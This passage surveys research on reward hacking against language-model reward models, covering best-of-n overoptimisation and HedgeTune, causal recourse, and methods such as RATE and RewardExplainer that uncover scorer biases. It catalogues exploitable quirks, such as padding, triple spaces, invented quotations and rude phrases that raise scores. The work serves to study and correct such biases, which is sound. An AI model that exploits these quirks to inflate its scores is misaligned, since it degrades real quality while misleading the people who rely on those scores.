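Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any selection method with an adjustable strength $\theta$, such as the number of candidates in best-of-n. Their definition requires that raising $\theta$ increases both the average score and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the language model's unaided outputs. Reward hacking occurs if true quality is lower at every setting beyond some $\theta^\dagger$ than at $\theta^\dagger$ itself, even though the score keeps rising. They call the point where the decline begins the hacking threshold. In the invented example, the threshold is 12 or 13 candidates, which give the same expected quality.

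Their main theorem covers methods that shift probability towards higher scores in a regular way as $\theta$ increases, including best-of-n. It shows that, for any bounded measure of true quality, quality either moves in one direction as $\theta$ increases or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking), or fall steadily. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but only the second of these patterns is reward hacking. For very large $n$, best-of-n picks from the very top of the ranking, so it eventually loses quality only if $m$ is falling there.

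The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose quality equals $u$ up to the 90th percentile, is 0 from there to the 99th, and is 1 above that. The expected quality of the best-of-n winner is about 0.52 at $n=3$, 0.28 at $n=25$ and 0.99 at $n=500$, so it rises, falls and rises again as $n$ grows. The proof relies on a result about averages of a fixed function, but the function averaged in the proof changes with $\theta$.

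For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if $m$ itself turns at most once. Integrating by parts and then differentiating gives, for a smooth $m$,

$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 m'(u)\,(-\ln u)\,u^n\,du$$

Since $-\ln u$ is positive, each place $u$ in the ranking contributes to the integral with the sign of the slope $m'(u)$. Suppose quality rises up to place $u_0$ and falls after it. If we divide the integral by $u_0^n$, every positive contribution shrinks as $n$ grows and every negative one gets larger in size, so $f'(n)$ can change sign at most once, from positive to negative.

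If quality changes direction only once as $n$ grows, anyone choosing $n$ by trial can safely stop when quality starts to fall. Without that assumption, a fall at 25 candidates doesn't show what will happen at 500, though few people would want to rely on a scorer that is wrong about nine in every hundred outputs near the top.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported experiments showing this rise and fall in true quality in 2022, before there was a theory of it, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its preferences, and then optimised against those proxies. Much of the later work, including that of Khalaf and colleagues, uses the same design because it makes true quality easy to measure.

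### Choosing how hard to select

Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the peak of the quality curve. It requires a sample of outputs with two scores each, one from the scorer and one for true quality, which could come from a stronger but more expensive judge. HedgeTune replaces the scorer's numbers with places in the ranking and finds the strength at which the slope of expected quality is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

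$$\int_0^1 m(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor $1 + n \ln u$ is negative for places $u$ below $e^{-1/n}$, which is 0.92 at $n = 12$, and positive above it. The equation therefore holds when the quality of outputs above this cut-off no longer outweighs that of outputs below it. In the invented example the solution is $n = 12.49$, which HedgeTune rounds to 12.

The same method tunes two gentler alternatives. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the score has no influence, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, keeps the highest-scoring output from a random number of draws, one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$. Its KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible for the same average score. Because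 reinforcement learning on a reward model is usually meant to reach this minimum, the analysis suggests that trained models will overshoot in a similar way, to the extent that training reaches it.

Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods in two settings. In the first, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and treated one reward model's scores as true quality. They then built a faulty scorer that agreed with true quality except among the best summaries, where it reversed the order. Even with only the top 5% affected, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ did about 10% better than plain best-of-n from roughly 50 candidates onwards, measured by the probability that the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10% in true reward. Because the researchers introduced the fault themselves, the gain shows that hedging works when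 such a fault exists, but not how often real scorers have one.

In the second setting, the gold scores came from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The proxies were 44-million-parameter models trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its preferences, in some cases with 25% of the labels corrupted. Khalaf and colleagues applied each proxy to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, and they report the results as curves, without a summary figure. Overshoot was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. With some proxies, gold reward fell from the first extra draw, so it was best not to select at all. In a few runs, gold reward rose late in the curve. Where there was a peak, soft best-of-n with a suitable $\lambda$ reached it and then stayed nearly level as the number of candidates grew. Finding that $\lambda$ required the gold scores, which came from another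 reward model that may have quirks of its own.

HedgeTune also has the least data on the outputs most likely to be selected. At $n = 100$, half of all winners come from above the 99.3rd percentile, and a calibration set of 1,000 outputs contains about seven of those. The number HedgeTune returns limits selection for every kind of output. If the highest-scoring answers are a mixture of padded and excellent ones, a smaller $n$ reduces the chance of getting either. Telling them apart requires knowing why each one scored highly, which explanations are supposed to show.

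### Adding an explanation

Let $g$ be a surrogate of the scorer, as in the previous section, and let $\Delta$ stand for the change that an edit causes, so that $\Delta R$ is the change in score. Adding and subtracting $\Delta g$ and $\Delta R$ gives

$$\Delta T = \Delta g + \underbrace{(\Delta R - \Delta g)}_{\text{explanation error}} + \underbrace{(\Delta T - \Delta R)}_{\text{scorer error}}$$

The identity makes sense only if $T$ and $R$ share a unit. The Bradley-Terry model provides one, because the difference between two scores in this model is the log-odds that a judge prefers one output to the other. $\Delta R$ is then the scorer's predicted log-odds that a judge prefers the edited version to the original, and $\Delta T$ is the log-odds given by people's actual choices.

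A perfectly faithful explanation has $\Delta g = \Delta R$ for every edit. That removes the explanation error and leaves the scorer error untouched, so an editor with a perfect explanation faces the same risk of gaming as someone who optimises the score directly. With an imperfect explanation the risk can be larger. If the explanation error is never larger than $\varepsilon_g$ in size and the scorer error never larger than $\varepsilon_R$, then

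$$\Delta T \ge \Delta g - \varepsilon_g - \varepsilon_R \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta T \ge \Delta R - \varepsilon_R$$

An editor who relies on the surrogate needs a predicted gain larger than both errors combined to be sure of an improvement, whereas an editor who optimises the score directly has to overcome only one. The earlier winner's curse argument also applies, with $g$ in place of the score and $R$ in place of true quality. The surrogate overstates the score of the edit it ranks highest by at least as much as it overstates the score of the edit that really scores highest.

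The argument that nobody should use explanations to improve outputs assumes that the editor uses them only as a substitute for the score.

### Three candidate edits

Take the toy scorer from the previous section, $R = 2c + 0.5\min(l, 6) + s$, and suppose that true quality is

$$T = 2c - 0.2\max(0,\, l - 4)$$

Correctness counts in full towards true quality, each hundred words beyond 400 lowers it by 0.2, and style makes no difference. The draft is the same plain, half-correct 300-word answer, which scores 2.5 and has a true quality of 1. The editor has time for one edit: pad the draft to 1,000 words, rewrite it in a confident style, or correct it.

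| Edit | $g$ | $R$ | $T$ | $\Delta g$ | Explanation error | Scorer error | $\Delta T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 6.0 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 3.5 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −1.2 |
| Restyled | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Corrected | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Optimising the score directly selects the padded answer, which is worse than the draft. Optimising the surrogate selects it too, by a wider margin. If the editor trusts the surrogate only for answers of up to 500 words, the padded answer is excluded, and the restyled and corrected answers tie at 3.5. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected quality of 1.5. If the editor also decides that a confident style has no value to the reader, the corrected answer wins.

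| Rule for choosing | Winner | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Padded | −0.2 |
| Surrogate | Padded | −0.2 |
| Surrogate, up to 500 words | Restyled or corrected (tie) | 1.0 or 2.0 |
| Surrogate, up to 500 words, style excluded | Corrected | 2.0 |

An editor could apply the same length limit to the scorer without using the explanation and would get the same tie, because the surrogate matches the scorer exactly in that range. The limit is also a crude protection, since an answer padded to exactly 500 words would score 3.5 and join the tie with a true quality of only 0.8.

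An explanation can contribute only at the last step. The restyled and corrected answers have the same $g$ and the same $R$, so no rule based on those two numbers can separate them. Only the surrogate's individual weights show that one edit gained its point through style and the other through correctness. The weights do not show which edit should get the point. That judgement has to come from a person, a correctness check or an earlier experiment. An editor who can make that judgement could reject the restyled answer without an explanation, but only after noticing that the edit had changed its style. Retraining the scorer to ignore style is another option, though the scorer may then reward some other quirk.

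The comparison also depends on the editor having to choose between edits. If edits took no effort and could all be combined, the highest score would go to a correct, confident answer of 600 words or more. At exactly 600 words, that answer has a true quality of 1.6, well above the draft. Direct optimisation can therefore improve an output even with a flawed scorer, as long as the scorer also rewards a real improvement that is not too hard to make. The surrogate is riskier because it predicts another half point for every extra hundred words, however long the answer is. An editor who followed it to 3,000 words would have a correct answer with a true quality of −3.2.

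Errors in an explanation can sometimes help. If a surrogate missed the scorer's preference for confidence, it would give the restyled answer no credit, and the corrected answer would win without any outside judgement. The surrogate's error in approximating the scorer would exactly cancel the scorer's own error on the restyled answer. This can't be relied on to happen by chance, but one line of research deliberately produces explanations that differ from the model in order to be right about the target.

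### When advice improves the target

Algorithmic recourse is the study of advice to people who want to change a model's decision about them, such as rejected loan applicants. König and colleagues, whose cough-drop example appeared earlier, distinguish acceptance, which is a changed prediction, from improvement. In the identity above, acceptance corresponds to $\Delta R$ and improvement to $\Delta T$.

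Changing a feature can alter the target only if the feature causes the target, directly or through other features. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of an insurer that predicts accident risk from whether the owner drives the car and whether the car is a minivan. In the example, driving the car is a cause of risk, while owning a minivan only indicates lower risk, because defensive drivers tend to buy minivans and the insurer can't observe defensiveness. Buying a minivan would therefore lower the predicted risk without making the driver any safer. If enough people did so, minivans would no longer indicate careful drivers, and a retrained model would stop predicting lower risk for their owners.

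The later paper turns the condition into an optimisation problem. It looks for the cheapest action $a$ that makes improvement sufficiently likely:

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid do(a), x) \ge \bar\gamma$$

$Y^{\text{post}}$ is the target after the action, $x$ describes the person beforehand, and $do(a)$ means that the person changes the feature, not just that they belong to a group with a different value. The scorer doesn't appear in the problem. König and colleagues argue that limiting people to improvements that the score reflects would be either redundant or unfair.

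They then prove when the score will still reflect the improvement. Suppose the scorer is the best possible predictor, no unobserved factor influences two or more of the variables, and people's new features stay within the range of the training data. If people then act only on causes, the average score after the action equals the actual probability of a good outcome among people who share the features that the action leaves unchanged, so the scorer error averages zero. It follows that if improvement has probability $\gamma$ and the model accepts scores above $t$, the probability of acceptance is at least $(\gamma - t)/(1-t)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, that is 0.9.

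Language-model scorers do not meet the assumption that the predictor is optimal, and the toy example shows why this matters. Length affects true quality in that example, which falls by 0.2 for each hundred words beyond 400. Padding the answer therefore changes a real cause of quality but makes the answer worse, because the scorer wrongly treats the extra length as an improvement. Useful advice has to identify a real effect and also get its sign and size right.

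König and colleagues compared their method, which aims at improvement, with standard counterfactual explanations and an earlier form of causal recourse, which both aim at acceptance. They used four datasets, each with a known causal model, and ten runs of 200 simulated people. One dataset predicts programming skill from causes such as a university degree and from indicators such as the number of commits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On this dataset, both acceptance-focused methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile. Their improvement rates were close to zero on all three datasets where gaming was possible. The new method recommended a degree or work experience, which improved skill but took more effort. Other models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data, usually rejected people who had followed the acceptance-focused advice, but accepted those who had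 followed the improvement-focused advice at nearly the same rate as the original model.

On the fourth dataset, where every feature was a cause, the acceptance-focused causal method did produce improvement, but only about half the time, because it aimed for a predicted probability just over 0.5. An editor who stops once a draft's score passes some threshold would have the same problem, even if the scorer had no quirks.

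### An exception for by-products

Advice to use only causal features can be stricter than necessary when people know how features are connected. In *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) consider a chain in which $X_1$ causes the target $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with $X_2 = \alpha Y$ plus noise. In their PhD admissions example, research ability is the target and recommendation letters are a by-product of it.

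Suppose the score rewards only $X_2$. A person with a fixed budget of effort can raise $X_2$ directly or work on $X_1$, which raises $Y$ and therefore $X_2$ as well. If costs are quadratic ($a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 1$), the split that maximises the score improves the target by

$$\Delta Y = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

The improvement is 0.89 when $\alpha = 2$ and 0.45 when $\alpha = 0.5$, compared with 1 if the score rewarded $X_1$ itself. Rewarding a by-product therefore works well when improving the target is an efficient way to produce it, but badly when faking it is easier. These figures quantify the exception that Miller and colleagues found. Rewarding internally consistent calculations might work well for this reason, because getting the steps right is an easy way for a writer to make them agree.

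### Advice when the model is retrained

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens when the developer retrains the model after people have followed its advice. They describe the features with a linear causal graph. A matrix $G_x$ adds up the effects of an action along every path through the graph, so an action $a$ changes the features by $G_x^\top a$ and the true outcome by $G_y^\top a$. The score is linear with weights $w$, effort has a quadratic cost matrix $C$, and $\kappa$ sets how readily people can act. The advice that maximises score minus cost is then

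$$a^* = \frac{\kappa}{2}\,C^{-1}G_x w$$

Substituting this into the two changes shows where gaming can occur:

$$\Delta R = \frac{\kappa}{2}\,w^\top G_x^\top C^{-1} G_x w \;\ge\; 0, \qquad \Delta T = \frac{\kappa}{2}\,G_y^\top C^{-1}G_x w$$

The score can never fall, but the outcome can improve or worsen. The score and the outcome change by the same amount if each weight in $w$ equals that feature's direct causal effect on the outcome. The formula for $a^*$ does not include the true effects $G_y$, so the advice is still optimised for acceptance. The developer uses causal knowledge when retraining the model on the features and outcomes that people would have after acting. The goal is a stable model, one that does not change when retrained on people's responses to it.

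Avasarala and colleagues tested the method on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. They condensed 23 variables into six features, such as repayment history and credit limit, and used regression to estimate the strength of each link in a causal graph they drew. The ratio of an ordinary model's prediction loss to the stable model's rose with $\kappa$, so the advantage of allowing for people's responses grew as it became easier for them to act. Retraining settled on a stable model at every $\kappa$ they tried. On a second, partly synthetic loan dataset, full retraining failed to settle at $\kappa$ of 5, 10 and 15. The mathematical guarantee of convergence covers only values below about $10^{-8}$ on either dataset, so it can't be used to predict when the method works in practice.

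This is weak evidence about gaming. No client changed any behaviour, and the outcome was the probability that a logistic regression had assigned from the same features, not actual repayment. If hidden wealth explains both a long repayment history and reliable payment, the regression will treat the history as a cause, and the simulation will count a cosmetic change to it as an improvement. The lower loss shows that the stable model predicts simulated responses better, but Avasarala and colleagues do not report how much of the simulated change was gaming.

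One of their results does apply to editing text. When they ruled out direct changes to a client's credit limit, the limit still changed substantially, because changes to other features affected it through the graph. Similarly, correcting an answer can add a missing step and make the answer longer, so an attribution that varies only length does not describe that edit.

### How much causal knowledge each method needs

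| Method | Knowledge required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues (later paper), advice for one person | Equations for every feature and for the target | That person's probability of improvement |
| The same paper, advice for a subgroup | The causal graph, with no unobserved common causes | Probability of improvement among similar people |
| König and colleagues (2021), acting only on causes | The causal graph, and a scorer that stays accurate when people act on causes | Improvement as reliable as the scorer |
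| Avasarala and colleagues | A linear graph with a weight on every link, and the costs of acting | A stable model |
| Yan and colleagues | Which features are linked, no unobserved common causes, and several rounds of observed responses | The graph itself, and from it the best scoring rules |

Nobody has such a graph for the features that reward models respond to, and Miller and colleagues proved that designing a score to produce improvement is at least as hard as discovering the graph. Yan and colleagues instead learn from people's reactions. They change the score, observe what people do and how the outcome changes, and repeat. For one class of cost functions, this takes as many rounds as there are features. A scorer's owner could do the same with writers, but would have to measure true quality in every round.

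An editor of text can measure $\Delta T$ for an edit without any causal graph by keeping both versions of an answer and asking readers which is better. A bank cannot do the same, because it never sees whether the same applicant would have repaid with a different degree. Repeating the reader comparison over many prompts would supply the outside judgement in the toy example. If readers have no preference between plain and confident versions, about 400 judged pairs would be enough to estimate the share choosing the confident one to within five percentage points.

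As with the verbose exercise answer described earlier, the comparison misleads if the rewrite changes the content too. It also gives only an average, and readers may be indifferent to confidence on most questions even though it can harm them when the answer is wrong.

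## Laboratory tests of explanations of reward models

Researchers can test whether a feature affects a reward model's score by rewriting a response to change that feature, then scoring both versions. This is closer to what an editor does than deleting words is, because each rewrite is a complete, fluent answer. But a language model usually does the rewriting, and it rarely changes only the intended feature.

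### Rewriting along preset attributes

Jiang and colleagues use a fixed list of 15 attributes, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. They start with two responses, one of which the reward model prefers. The language model GPT-4o finds the words in each response that are relevant to an attribute. It then makes the preferred response worse on that attribute and the rejected response better, keeping its changes close to those words. The reward model compares each rewrite with the other original response. A rewrite that flips the preference is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual.

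Jiang and colleagues tried this on 150 comparisons from each of three preference datasets, with three small open reward models. They counted how often at least one rewrite of each response reversed the preference. This happened in 69% of comparisons from a dataset about harmful requests, 80% from one about helpfulness, and 33% from HelpSteer2, which has much longer responses. Random changes by GPT-4o reversed it in 22%, 21% and 4%.

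The share of comparisons that an attribute flips is a rough measure of how much the scorer depends on it. Jiang and colleagues could check this measure because developers had trained only one of the three models, DeBERTa-large-v2, on the harmful-requests data. On that dataset, v2 was most sensitive to harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity to private information, and neutrality. Its ranking of attributes had little in common with the other models' rankings.

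In one example from the same dataset, v2 and an older version, v1, both preferred a response that revealed nothing about the owner of a phone number. Changing the response's manner, by altering its appropriateness or assertiveness, flipped v1's preference. Of the attribute changes that lowered v2's score most, only those to sensitivity and informativeness flipped its preference. The two scorers therefore agreed on the original comparison for different reasons, which could not be seen from their scores alone.

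The rewrites also exposed an unexpected quirk. GPT-4o often made a response less appropriate by adding "the hell" to "What do you mean?", and some scores went up. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs and tested five reward models on them. The three smallest models preferred the rude version in 75%, 51% and 56% of pairs. The other two, which have 8 billion parameters and ranked near the top of a reward model leaderboard, did so in 30% and 15%. A model that ignored the phrase would be expected to prefer the rude version in about 50% of pairs, so the 51% and 56% results suggest indifference to rudeness, and only the 75% result shows a clear preference for it.

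The flip rates are harder to interpret than these examples suggest. GPT-4o sees both scores and is told to make the response better or worse overall, as well as on the named attribute, so a rewrite for clarity may also fix a mistake. The flip rates also depend on how much GPT-4o edits. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the instruction to stay close to the relevant words, the share of comparisons in the helpfulness dataset with semifactuals for both responses fell from 74% to 13%. So in most of the remaining comparisons, all 15 rewrites of at least one response flipped the preference, whatever the attribute.

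Whether a change flips the model's preference also depends on how far apart the two original scores were, since a small change can reverse only a close comparison. An editor improving a draft needs to know which attributes matter when a poor response gets better, and these are not always the ones that matter when a good response gets worse. The rank correlation between the two rankings of attributes ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 across models and datasets.

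### Cancelling the rewriter's side effects

An average effect on the score avoids the dependence on close comparisons. Let $y(1)$ be a response with some feature and $y(0)$ the same response without it. The average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that the obvious estimate of a feature's effect, the average score of responses with the feature minus the average for those without it, also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the feature. If the negative reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, a scorer that responds only to typos will appear to respond to sentiment.

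Comparing each response with a single rewrite is better, but the rewriter has habits of its own. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects typos even when nobody has asked it to. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice. They change the feature, change it back, and compare the two rewritten versions with each other, leaving the original out. Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the feature to $w$. For a response that starts with the feature, the estimated effect is

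$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

and for a response that starts without it,

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

Reber and colleagues average $\delta$ over the dataset to get their estimate, which they call RATE. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews this way cost them about $60.

They tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

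| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that starting with a vowel has no effect on the score, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that it lowers the score by two points. Over the whole set, the dataset averages and the single-rewrite estimates drifted further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

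A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because length should hardly affect its output. Reber and colleagues resampled 9,374 film reviews so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. Estimates of length's effect based on dataset averages rose with this artificial correlation. Estimates from single rewrites were near zero but became slightly more negative as the correlation grew, while those from double rewrites stayed near zero.

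Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may fix typos, as long as it is equally likely to fix them when adding the feature as when removing it. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts, one for the side effects and one for everything else, so that a typo lowers the score by the same amount in a positive review as in a negative one. They present these as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate.

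The first assumption could easily fail for length, because a rewriter that lengthens an answer may add facts and one that shortens it may drop them. With the toy scorer from earlier, $R = 2c + 0.5\min(l,6) + s$, suppose the rewriter extends the plain, half-correct answer from 300 to 400 words and raises its correctness $c$ from 0.5 to 0.75, then undoes both changes when shortening it again. The longer version scores 3.5 and the shorter one 2.5. RATE would estimate an effect of 1.0 for the extra hundred words, although length accounts for only 0.5 of it. Rewriting twice cancels changes that the rewriter makes in both directions, but here the change in correctness reverses along with the length.

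For leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects than the dataset averages for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of using the dataset averages. NCSOFT designed another model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than it had appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

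The suggestion about length doesn't hold for every scorer, because the DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues tested favoured correct solutions only when they were padded. Developers also choose the training data for each scorer, so an estimate for one model is a poor guide to another.

### Searching for preferences that nobody listed

Both methods need someone to name the feature in advance. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose the features instead. For each feature $A$, they measure $R(A)$, the average change in score when a rewriter adds $A$ to a response, and $J(A)$, the share of cases in which a judge prefers the version with $A$. They use the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, in place of people. They count a feature as a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$.

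The search begins with prompts on a single topic, such as requests for opinions on political figures. Wang and colleagues collect answers from six open language models and score them. They flip the sign of the scores and show them with the answers to another language model, which lists features that separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. Because of the flip, this model describes the features of high-scoring answers as flaws. The researchers then measure $R$ and $J$ for each candidate feature, keep those that the scorer rates highest and the judge rates lowest, and ask for variations on them. After several rounds, they test the remaining features on new prompts, using three rewriters from different companies. Finally, they remove duplicates by hand, along with any features they don't consider undesirable.

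Wang and colleagues ran the search with 20 topics on Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. Seven topics produced 17 candidates, of which 10 held up on further unseen prompts for both the scorer and the judge. One was a preference for uncited quotations from named officials or agencies in answers about invented events. In one pair, the original answer says it can't provide information about a newspaper's publication history. The rewrite keeps this and adds that the editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, said, "That's false." Such additions raised the score by 1.1 to 1.3 points on average, depending on the rewriter.

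The strangest result was that extra spaces between words raised the score. One of the sampled political answers happened to contain a typo, so the language model proposed typos as a feature. Typos and repeated words lowered the score, but in the next round the search reached extra spaces, and then triple spaces. On unseen prompts, tripling every space raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Claude chose the triple-spaced version in 2% of cases.

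An explanation that Skywork-V2-8B rewards triple spaces would be true for some topics and badly wrong for others. When Wang and colleagues measured the effect on all 20 topics, it was clearly positive in 11 and clearly negative in seven. It reached +2.4 when people sought support for a conspiracy theory and −3.7 when they asked for a draft of a workplace email. The effect of more ordinary features also varies by topic. List formatting made no difference to the score on a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.3 points when users asked for how-to guides. An editor needs to know where an explanation applies, and a single average over many topics, like the one RATE reports, doesn't show this.

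Wang and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds of variation improved their search. They gave three versions of the search the same budget of 320 candidate features. One made four variations of each surviving candidate over five rounds, another made eight over three rounds, and the third proposed all 320 at once. They rated each version by adding up the score effects of the features it found, discounting features that resembled stronger ones. The five-round search did best and the all-at-once search worst, but they ran each version only once, and only six topics yielded anything to compare. They acknowledge that a firm conclusion would need more runs.

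In another experiment, Wang and colleagues checked what the search might miss by planting a bias in a reward model. They added a fixed bonus whenever a response contained section headers, a list, or an opening such as "Sure". For the judge they used the same model with the bonus turned into a penalty, and they added random noise to both. They ran only the first step, in which the language model proposes features. It was most likely to name the planted feature when the sampled answers included a good share with the feature and a good share without it. A feature that the sampled answers never contain can't come up at this step, although later variations may reach it, as happened with triple spaces.

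The first step also named the planted opening when the noise almost drowned out the bonus. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the language model isn't strictly proposing features that separate high scores from low ones. A language model might guess headers, lists and eager openings without seeing any scores. The test would be more convincing with an odd feature such as triple spacing. Each condition had only ten runs, so the error bars are wide.

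### Training an explainer on the scorer's reactions

A search of this kind has to start again for every topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read a pair of scored responses and state directly why one scored higher. The paper calls each stated reason a mechanism, for example "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity."

They check a mechanism with two edits. A rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. The explainer first learns from mechanisms that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 response pairs. It then generates several mechanisms for each of 4,000 further pairs, and He and colleagues train it to favour those that passed both checks over those that did not. They tested the explainer on 300 unseen pairs, with three mechanisms for each.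 The results below are for FsfairX, with an explainer built on the small open model Qwen3-4B.

| Source of the mechanisms | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers the score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
| Explainer after the first stage | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% |
| Explainer after both stages | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |

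After the first stage, the explainer was slightly worse than GPT-4o, its teacher, so the gain came from the scorer's responses. Results were similar for two other reward models, whose best explainers passed both tests 41% and 45% of the time. For one of those models, He and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and the share passing both tests ranged from 42.9% to 44.5%.

The low figure for contrastive explanations is weak evidence about the method of Jiang and colleagues, because GPT-4o chose only three of the 15 preset attributes for each pair in this comparison, whereas the original method tries all 15 and reports which ones flip the preference. An attribute such as "verbosity" also doesn't show whether the scorer rewards more or less of it.

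Even in the best result, more than half of the mechanisms fail at least one test, and the tests are lenient, since any movement in the right direction counts, however small. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, a mechanism would pass both tests a quarter of the time. He and colleagues also train the explainer on the same kind of test that they use to grade it, so it can raise its pass rate by naming behaviours whose edits also introduce other improvements.

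One of their examples shows how this could happen. The question is why cattle can fly, and the mechanism is that the response answers directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response rambles about cattle that "have wings or the ability to fly" but are not naturally capable of flight. The rewriter puts "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rises from 0.3 to 3.0. This edit puts a direct answer first, but it also adds a clear, correct statement that the muddled response lacked. Removing the direct opening from the better response lowered its score by only 1.3, and the edited version still concluded that cattle cannot fly.

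In another example, a user asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $v = -1$. Both responses are wrong. The higher-scoring one works through the steps and arrives at 24, and the lower-scoring one gives 4 with 95% confidence. The proposed mechanism, that the response explains its solution step by step, passes both tests. Adding steps to the second response raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the first lowered its score by 3.6. He and colleagues told the rewriter not to fix mistakes. If it obeyed, adding steps raised the score of an answer that stayed wrong. The explanation is faithful, but an editor who acted on it here would be gaming the scorer.

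### From mechanisms to a corrected scorer

Mechanisms like these may be more useful to the scorer's developer than to an editor. He et al. collected mechanisms from 50 scored pairs for each reward model. They kept those that passed both tests and came from pairs where the scorer disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, then merged and filtered what remained. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this left six mechanisms, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, and precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer look well calibrated.

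To teach the scorer to ignore these behaviours, He and colleagues took pairs with a known human preference and had GPT-4o insert one of the behaviours into the rejected response. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the insertion had worked and that the preferred response was still better. This left 811 pairs for FsfairX, which the researchers mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs for further training. Because any extra training might improve a scorer, they also trained a control copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

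Two benchmarks measure resistance to superficial features, RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, and a third, JudgeBench, measures general ability to pick the better response.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Control | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| | JudgeBench | 58.57 | 59.43 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
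| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| | JudgeBench | 63.51 | 61.60 | 62.18 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |
| | JudgeBench | 70.69 | 71.47 | 70.29 |

On RewardHackBench, FsfairX gained 7.6 points with the targeted data, while the control gained 4.6. Ordinary training data therefore accounts for about 60% of FsfairX's improvement and about 70% of RM-Mistral's. The mechanisms account for more of the improvement on JudgeBiasBench, where the targeted models beat the control by 5.3 and 4.4 points.

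Skywork, initially the strongest of the three, hardly benefited. Its targeted version beat the control by 0.4 points on RewardHackBench and 0.3 on JudgeBiasBench, but scored 1.2 points lower on JudgeBench. He and colleagues report one figure for each retrained model and don't show how much results vary over repeated runs, so differences this small may be noise. Skywork may have had fewer of these quirks to correct. It also received less targeted data, 528 pairs against FsfairX's 811.

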